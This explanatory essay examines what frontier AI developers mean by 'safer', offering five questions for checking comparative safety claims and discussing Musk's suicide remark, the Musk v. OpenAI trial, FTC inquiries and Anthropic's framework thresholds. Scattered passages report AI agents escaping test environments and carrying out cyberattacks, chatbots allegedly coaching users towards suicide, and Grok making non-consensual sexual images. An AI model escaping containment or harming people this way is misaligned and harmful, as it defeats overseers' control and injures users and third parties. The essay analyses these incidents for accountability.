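# What frontier AI developers mean by "safer", and how far their claims can be compared

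## Four things AI developers mean when they say they are safer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Several of these companies tell customers, governments and recruits, outright or by implication, that they are safer than their rivals. These claims are hard to judge, partly because developers and governments worry about different things, and each can sincerely use "safe" in a sense the others would not accept. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries about an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, worries about a world where only a handful of institutions have advanced AI. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wants an AI system that cares about the truth, and governments don't want a hostile state to get ahead of them.

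### The companies and the basic terms

Ten developers recur in arguments about AI safety. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, started xAI in 2023 and it makes Grok. His rocket company, SpaceX, has owned xAI since February 2026 (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). Meta owns Facebook and WhatsApp. Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer. The other four are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen).

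Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it by training it further. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Companies often call this "open source", although they seldom publish the training data too. Mistral and the four Chinese developers have published the weights of many models. Meta used to do this, and in August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that it would soon start again for some models.

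Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. In its current *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2026) names three: training the model to decline harmful requests, standing instructions that take priority over the user's, and filters that check queries about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and precautions against theft of the model's weights. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's own machines, so people who download open weights get the model without them. The downloaded model still has its trained-in refusals, but anyone with the weights can try to train them out.

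A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these documents. The core of a framework is a threshold paired with a response. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its filters, adversarial testing and security.

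Some companies commit to more than others in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve provided for safeguards on released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. None of the twelve came from Mistral or a Chinese developer.

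Most of these frameworks exist to limit catastrophic risk, which generally means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of people losing control of AI systems. Companies' definitions vary, so two companies that both commit to managing "catastrophic risk" may be committing to different things. Anthropic means "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and expressly declines to adopt any statute's definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the definition in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, which sets specific thresholds. xAI (2025) used the same definition in an earlier version of its framework, but added that its concerns went beyond the statute.

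### The four meanings

Anthropic is the clearest advocate of safety as a lower chance of catastrophe. The dangers are misuse, chiefly for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI itself. The aim is to protect everyone, including people who never use the product. A careful developer tests its models, installs safeguards and holds a model back when something looks wrong. It also influences its rivals, which adopt its published techniques and match its practices so as not to lose recruits. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that, if this works, the world faces less danger from AI with Anthropic in it than it would without. This claim is about the whole industry, so it is much broader than the claim that Claude is a safer product than Grok.

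Musk argues that a powerful AI's own character could lead it to preserve humanity. In a July 2023 talk, which Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (2023), he said that the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with that character would find humanity more interesting than its absence, and so would have a reason to keep it. The danger here is a powerful AI with no such interest, and the protection is the AI's character, whereas Anthropic also relies on outside controls. Musk's company xAI also applies the idea to the answers users receive. In February 2026 an xAI spokesperson said that Grok 4.20 pursued "maximum truth" while ideology had crippled every other major model, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. In this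 case the danger is a model whose maker has taught it to evade or mislead, and the protection is for users. Musk's strongest statement of the general claim is that "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes that line in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”* and hopes that Musk will one day live up to it.

Zuckerberg sees the danger as concentration of power, with control of the most capable AI held by a few companies, governments or people, or by the AI itself. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on August 10, 2026, presents balance of power as "the foundation of safety". It proposes protecting individuals against institutions by giving everyone a superintelligent agent, so that competing interests check one another. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person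 would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself. Mistral defends open weights on similar grounds, warning in a statement in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

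Under national-security alignment, the danger comes from abroad, and a developer counts as safe if its AI strengthens its own state and is available for that state's lawful purposes. The aim is to protect the citizens of that state and its allies by staying ahead of rivals. Friendly governments get the strongest systems early, and rivals are kept short of the chips they would need to catch up. The natural advocates are governments, as buyers and regulators, while developers tend to use the idea to support some other argument. Zuckerberg, for example, bluntly argues that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting national-security problem than any specific issue that arises in developing it.

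### No developer holds only one

Every company that has written about these positions at length holds more than one of them. xAI opens its current framework with truth-seeking as its mission, then covers many of the same risks as Anthropic: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation. xAI calls the exact scenarios for loss of control speculative, but still tests its models for deception and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the 2023 talk, Musk objected to a "unipolar" future in which one company monopolises AI, a concern Zuckerberg shares.

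Zuckerberg devotes a section of his essay to American leadership, where he supports export controls on chips. Elsewhere he proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can fix weak points in critical systems before the public gets access. Meta also has a safety framework with thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and Zuckerberg says the company's independent directors are gaining the power to approve the safety criteria for each release.

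Anthropic also appeals to national security. One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt to AI development is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), he argued for denying China advanced chips, and also asked for civil-liberties legislation and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance inside democracies. The second request reflects a concern about concentrated power. Anthropic also does defence work. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were working with the military. Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed the industry's turn to military use as an emerging harm, whereas a national-security advocate would count the same contracts as a benefit.

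A list of the dangers a company mentions does little to distinguish it from the others. Companies differ more clearly in what they give up when reducing one danger would increase another. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk from biological and chemical weapons, but would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Amodei wants to act sooner. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slowing the improvement of the models themselves, in large part because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

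### What scholars count as AI safety

Academics have not settled what the term covers either. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions in *What Is AI Safety?*. The broadest counts research as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. A narrower "catastrophic" definition confines the field mainly to disasters from future systems. They find it used in mission statements and introductory texts, sometimes alongside a broad definition that the same text appears to endorse. An "engineering" definition limits the field to work that uses safety engineering techniques, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

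Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains why the field's standard research programmes belong together and whether using it helps to reduce harm. They prefer the broad definition because the catastrophic one makes bias, privacy and misinformation marginal, and the engineering one excludes philosophical work and regulatory proposals that also aim to reduce harm.

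Even so, the broad definition would not resolve the disagreement between Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count private concentration of power among the topics it covers, but they write that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, which makes Zuckerberg's claim a borderline case. They also observe that safety researchers assume the outcome they are trying to prevent is harmful and measurable. Developers who disagree about which outcomes to fear do not share that starting point.

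In a separate objection from safety engineering, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI researchers have confused safety with a system doing what its makers intend. A delivery robot that meets every requirement for speed and accuracy also needs a requirement not to run anybody over. The objection applies to Meta, which defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals. An agent could do that perfectly and still injure a third party, so protecting third parties depends on the "legal and safety boundaries" that Zuckerberg mentions in passing.

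Some evidence suggests that AI safety research is broader than its reputation. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023. They sorted the risks into eight types, and the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, an ordinary reliability problem. From this they argue against tying safety to human extinction, a framing that may put off researchers with other motives and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. The count deserves some caution because the search included papers on "robust" machine learning, which favours work on noisy data, and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge those omissions, and they did screen out papers that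 gave no safety motive.

The disagreement also shows in who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or on AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The subjects are less separate than the people, since about half the authors with two or more papers had work that touched on both. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a scheme by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh in which relations between the two fields range from "radical confrontation" to "critical bridging".

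The developers' frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks. Among the twelve that METR compared, only Cohere's and NVIDIA's list unlawful discrimination as a risk. Anthropic addresses non-catastrophic harms in other documents. A strong framework is therefore little evidence of how well a company handles bias or privacy.

### Who has to judge

Many people outside the field have to judge these claims to make decisions. A buyer chooses which company's model to let into its records and its customers' conversations, and may care more about reliability and privacy than about extinction. An investor has to price the risk that a safety failure, or a regulator's response to one, will cost money. SpaceX warned investors in its first share prospectus that xAI faced regulatory risk under European, Californian and New York law, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says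 initial US S-1 filing* (2026). California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so its regulators must decide whether a company has followed its own framework. Journalists decide whether to repeat the word "safer" and whose meaning of it to explain.

Job applicants may influence AI developers more than they realize. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice at Anthropic persuaded them to join. Amodei reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice, and has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. If this is right, developers will compete on whatever applicants, customers and the media reward, including practices that look careful but don't make anyone safer.

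## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

When a developer calls itself safer, it usually leaves out the details needed to check the claim. These are which harms it means, who is protected from them, what baseline it is using, what mechanism makes the difference, and what period the claim covers. Readers can check a claim that includes all five, though it may still be false.

### The five questions

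To answer "Safe from what?", the speaker has to name a harm. If they don't, listeners supply their own, and a good record on one danger passes for a good record on all of them. Even a single dispute can involve very different dangers. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people towards violence or suicide (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arkansas also cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of their test environments (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). OpenAI could fix the medical advice without making its agents any easier to contain.

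The question "safe for whom?" matters because the person harmed is often not the customer. Two state attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualized images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A British lawmaker has also sued over fake images of her made with Grok, and Musk's AI company denies liability, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). A person shown in a fake image may never have used Grok, so a count of harm to users would miss them. An average over all users can also hide a higher risk to one group. OpenAI answered the states partly by describing its protections for teenagers, but those are little evidence of safety for vulnerable adults.

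A claim's baseline is what it compares the developer with, which may be a rival, the developer's own past, or a world without the developer. OpenAI told the states that it would keep improving ChatGPT's protections for children. This compares ChatGPT with its own past, and it could be true even if ChatGPT were still worse than every competitor. Amodei's argument that the world is safer with Anthropic in it uses a world without Anthropic as the baseline, so testing Claude against Grok could not settle it. A speaker who doesn't state the baseline can later choose whichever comparison looks best.

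The mechanism is what the developer does that is meant to reduce the harm. Without one, nobody can tell whether a good safety record comes from design or luck, or guess whether it will continue with the next model. A stated mechanism can also be checked for consistency, because it should apply to whoever states it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that AI developers could be safe only if they were free of the need to make financial returns. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, so his criterion would make xAI unsafe as well as OpenAI.

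The last question is what period the claim covers. Developers replace their models every few months, so a result for one version soon describes a product that few people use. Short records are also weak evidence about rare events. No developer has caused a catastrophe, so the lack of one does not distinguish a company from its rivals, and a regulator can infer almost nothing from it about the next five years.

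### Musk's claim about suicides

In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk made a comparative claim specific enough to work through. He had given the company $38 million, and he accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. In a deposition (sworn testimony before trial), he said that "nobody" had killed themselves because of Grok, but that "apparently they have because of ChatGPT". The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has ‘Cleaner Track Record’* dates the recording to September (2025) and says the remark about ChatGPT referred to lawsuits against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'* reports that the subject came up during questions about a March 2023 open letter Musk had signed. The letter called on laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's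 best model.

Four of the five answers are in the sentence or close to it. The harm is suicide, the people at risk are users, the baseline is a rival, and the period runs from each chatbot's launch to September 2025. Musk did not give the fifth, the mechanism. The claim becomes: "Between each chatbot's launch and September 2025, ChatGPT caused at least one of its users to die by suicide, and Grok caused none of its users to do so, for reasons not given."

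Restated this way, the claim does not account for how many people use each product or how long each has been available. According to the states' lawsuits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, and a much more popular chatbot would face more lawsuits even if each conversation carried the same risk. ChatGPT also launched in November 2022, a year before Grok.

Causation is harder to establish. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 9,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die by suicide every year even if it had no effect on anyone, and some would have talked to it shortly before they died. To show that the chatbot contributed, an investigator would have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, or study what it told a particular person and what else was happening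 in that person's life. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI are attempting the second kind of proof, and chat records can be strong evidence, but a filed complaint is still an allegation. Musk acknowledges this by saying "apparently" about ChatGPT. He doesn't hedge his claim that nobody has died by suicide because of Grok, though he would need to know about every Grok user who died to support it, while a single proven case would support his claim about ChatGPT. He could have known only that he had heard of no such case involving Grok.

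Musk's claim also covers only one harm, suicide. Axios noted that by the time of the trial, Grok had a record of posting racist messages, creating sexual images of real adults without their consent and generating explicit images of children. This record doesn't contradict his claim, but it undercuts the broader conclusion that Grok has the cleaner safety record. The OECD incident database entry *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026) noted in February that both products faced scrutiny over user safety.

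### The two safety records at trial

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and neither company's safety record was formally at issue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, but the subject kept coming up because Musk's case depended partly on his motives. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, he told jurors that OpenAI began as a non-profit because he was worried about AI safety and about companies like Google controlling the technology alone. Making AI less dangerous and keeping it out of one company's sole control are different meanings of safety, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

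Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk's side tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. Fortune (2026) reported the judge's observation that Musk, despite the risks he described, was building a company "in the exact same space". When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, Musk replied that reading such things doesn't make a person racist or sexist. Savitt also asked what he knew about OpenAI's own precautions. Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe, and he didn't recognise the term "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI publishes such documents itself and calls them "model cards". Musk was therefore comparing the two companies without knowing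 a basic source of evidence about either.

The most direct comparison came from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety and was called by Musk's lawyers. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Campbell and two other witnesses that day each suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. But Campbell also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The concession is somewhat more credible because it hurt the side that had called Campbell, but it is one person's opinion, and Campbell's inside knowledge was of OpenAI. It also concerns what the companies do to prevent harm, so it doesn't contradict Musk's claim about how many people had died. A company with the better approach can still have more deaths linked to its product if far more people use it.

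Another witness, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, described the winner-take-all struggle over AI as a threat in itself. If Russell is right, ranking the two companies leaves out part of the danger, because both are in that struggle.

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so their verdict did not settle which company was safer. Their role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that substantial evidence supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by hiring away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the verdict a "terrible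 precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

### Choosing the denominator

Even if someone established how many deaths each chatbot had caused, the comparison would still depend on what they divided the deaths by. The figures below are invented and do not describe ChatGPT, Grok or any other real product.

| Invented figures for one year | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms | 10 | 1 |
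| Users | 800 million | 30 million |
| Harms per 100 million users | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| Average use per person | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| Total use | 16 billion hours | 3 billion hours |
| Harms per billion hours | 0.63 | 0.33 |

B looks ten times safer by simple count. A looks safer per user, since B's rate is about 2.7 times as high. B looks safer again per hour of use, because its users spend five times as long with it as A's users spend with A. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct. A health official deciding where to send investigators might care most about the count, because it shows how many people were harmed. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would want the rate per user, ideally among teenagers. An employer whose staff will use the product all day might prefer the rate per hour.

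B has so few users that it would probably have a year without harms even if it were no safer than A. At A's rate of harm per user, the expected number of harms among B's 30 million users is 0.375 (30 million × 10 ÷ 800 million). If harms are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is then e<sup>−0.375</sup>, or about 69 per cent. A common statistical rule of thumb says that when nothing has happened in *n* cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in *n*. For B, that is 3 in 30 million, eight times A's rate. Any claim that nobody was harmed by the less popular product has this weakness. The table reverses the ranking, but B's single harm there is too little evidence to show that B is more dangerous per user.

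Risk researchers knew long before chatbots that whether something has become safer can depend on the measure used. The standard example comes from the physicists Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch, who examined accidents in American coal mines between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell substantially, while deaths per thousand miners rose slightly. Each miner was producing much more coal, so each ton exposed fewer people to danger, but a miner's working life was no safer. The psychologist Paul Slovic later used the example to argue that the right measure depends on one's point of view. Deaths per ton make sense for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, while a union leader would look at deaths per miner.

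AI developers could produce the same effect without being dishonest. If people start giving a chatbot ten times as many routine tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets, its harms per conversation will fall even if it treats people in crisis exactly as before. A developer that reports only this rate can then announce a large improvement in safety.

In *Defining Risk* (1984), Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope argued that choosing a definition of risk is a political act, because it expresses a view about which bad consequences matter and how much. A definition that counts only deaths, for example, gives no weight to illness or injury, and one that adds up all deaths treats a worker who accepted a danger the same as a neighbour who did not. They compared ways of producing energy and showed that the ranking changed with the definition. Once people agree on a definition, though, measuring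 the risk is an ordinary factual matter. Their method was meant to make the value judgements explicit so that people could argue about them. Checking a comparative safety claim therefore involves asking why the speaker chose that measure and whether the ranking would stay the same under a reasonable alternative.

### What American law requires

US consumer law makes a similar distinction between claims that can be checked and claims that can't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its policy statements from the early 1980s, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The agency generally doesn't act against "puffery", meaning obvious exaggeration or vague praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. An advertiser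 must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a company that advertises first and tests afterwards has broken the rule even if the results support the claim.

The amount of evidence the FTC considers reasonable depends on factors such as the product, the cost of getting proof and the damage if the claim is false. For claims about health and safety, the FTC usually expects scientific evidence. If a company advertises a particular kind of support, such as "independent tests show", it must have that support. Comparisons with a named rival are legal, and the FTC holds them to the same standard as other claims.

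xAI's statement that Grok pursues "maximum truth" is probably puffery, since nobody could say what would count as falling short. "Our chatbot encouraged self-harm in half as many test conversations as theirs" is plainly objective. So is a claim that one contract contains more guardrails than another, which OpenAI made about its agreement with the Pentagon. "Safer" alone falls somewhere in between, and its context can decide the matter. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court considered the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan was puffery by itself, but that it became a misleading statement of fact when Papa John's ran it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not proved that the slogan influenced buyers. By the same reasoning, "the safer AI" printed above a chart of test results is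 more exposed to a legal challenge than the same words on a billboard.

These rules give companies a reason to stay vague, since vague claims are harder to challenge. They also don't cover everything an executive says, such as Musk's deposition answer, which was testimony rather than advertising. If xAI put the same sentence on a page selling Grok, it would need evidence for the word "nobody".

The state lawsuits test the use of the word "safe" under similar state laws. Arkansas says OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing of serious risks, and it seeks $10,000 for each violation of its deceptive-practices law. The case depends on what OpenAI told people and what it knew at the time, so Arkansas could win without showing that ChatGPT is worse than any rival. OpenAI says the product has protections suited to users' ages. It also told the Associated Press that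 it wants policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC is now looking at some of the same questions nationally. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the agency confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, in an inquiry it had opened that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported incidents in which their agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the FTC sent each of them a civil subpoena. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned potential violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

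*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants marketing materials as well as records of security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. With these, its lawyers could compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew, as they would need to do in a deception case. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

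*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that it expected disproportionate attention from the government, and it said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

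The FTC chose the first two companies to subpoena after they had disclosed incidents themselves, and it has said that more organisations will receive demands, so the list of subpoenaed companies should not be read as a safety ranking. A company that looked less carefully for such incidents, or kept quiet about them, might have attracted less attention. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), an earlier FTC inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers went to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI. Anthropic was not among them.

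## Checking the claim to lower the risk of catastrophe

Anthropic's leaders think AI could cause a catastrophe, and they build some of the most capable AI in the world. Their justification has four premises: someone will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, the world is better off with a careful developer at the frontier, that developer's good practices spread to its rivals, and it makes real sacrifices when they are necessary for safety. Each premise needs different evidence, and some have much better support than others.

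OpenAI started from a similar premise. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in litigation between them, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought someone other than Google should do it first. OpenAI has since put more weight on releasing models gradually, arguing that society adapts better to small steps than to one large jump. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, emphasises scientific caution and has urged the industry not to move fast and break things. Both companies' arguments depend on the premise that someone will build powerful AI anyway, but they rely less heavily than Anthropic's on rivals copying the company making the argument.

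### Whether someone would build it anyway

The main evidence is how closely matched the competitors are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, another developer would probably have equally capable models within a year even if Anthropic closed tomorrow.

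This shows that one company can't prevent powerful AI by staying out, but not that powerful AI would arrive just as soon without that company. Each company could truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, but the competitors are close together partly because people keep acting on this premise. Worry about Google helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI went on to start Anthropic and xAI.

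Governments could also change the pace. Amodei wants American law to limit how fast AI improves and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, so he evidently doesn't think the current speed is inevitable. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold roughly that belief. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and if they are right, it hardly matters whether the company that builds it first is careful.

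### Whether a careful developer lowers the total risk

A developer can be safer than all its rivals and still make the world more dangerous. Suppose four developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or about 7.8 per cent. If a fifth developer joins with an independent chance of only 0.5 per cent, the total rises to 1 − (0.98<sup>4</sup> × 0.995), or about 8.2 per cent.

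The newcomer lowers the total risk only if it changes what the others do, for example by taking their customers or persuading them to be more careful. In this invented case, it would have to cut each rival's risk from 2 per cent to less than about 1.88 per cent. If competition from the newcomer instead made the others hurry and raised each one's risk to 2.2 per cent, the total would be about 9 per cent.

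Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gains in practice don't justify the race to superintelligence. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can influence others without being in the lead.

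The claim that Anthropic's presence makes the world safer overall is, for now, plausible but unproven. Settling it would require knowing whether Anthropic's launches have led rivals to bring forward releases or cut tests short, and how often its example has led them to delay releases or extend tests. Most of that evidence is inside the rival companies.

### Whether good practices spread

There is better evidence that practices spread. OpenAI published a safety framework within three months of Anthropic's first one, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But Anthropic can't take credit for every later framework, because sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that same month to write one.

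A more recent case is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Later that month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that advocated similar steps. By November, OpenAI had what Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". This sequence fits Amodei's theory, but pressure from the White House could explain it just as well.

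Weaker practices can spread in the same way. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both made parts of their frameworks depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic moved in their direction the following year. Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they turn down about what attracts recruits.

### From threat model to release decision

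A safety framework is supposed to turn a general worry into a decision about a particular model. The AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy is a good example because the company came close to it in 2026 and may have crossed it.

The process starts with a threat model, a description of how the harm would come about. Here the worry is that recursive self-improvement could become too fast for safety research, and everyone outside the company, to keep up. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the point at which it would consider the threat serious. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and in 2026 the practical question was whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's progress. In their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind called its thresholds "critical capability levels" and OpenAI sorted capabilities into "high" and "critical".

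Next, the developer tests whether the model has reached the threshold, which is often difficult. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do research by itself in the key fields. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models were scoring so near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

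Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may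 imminently meet" the policy's definition.

When a model reaches or nears a threshold, the developer has to decide which safeguards it needs. For AI that does research inside the company, these include monitoring the agents, confining them to isolated environments, and having people review their code changes. For biological weapons, the main safeguard is a filter. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company had not noticed this earlier, and it downgraded the verdict it had given in February.

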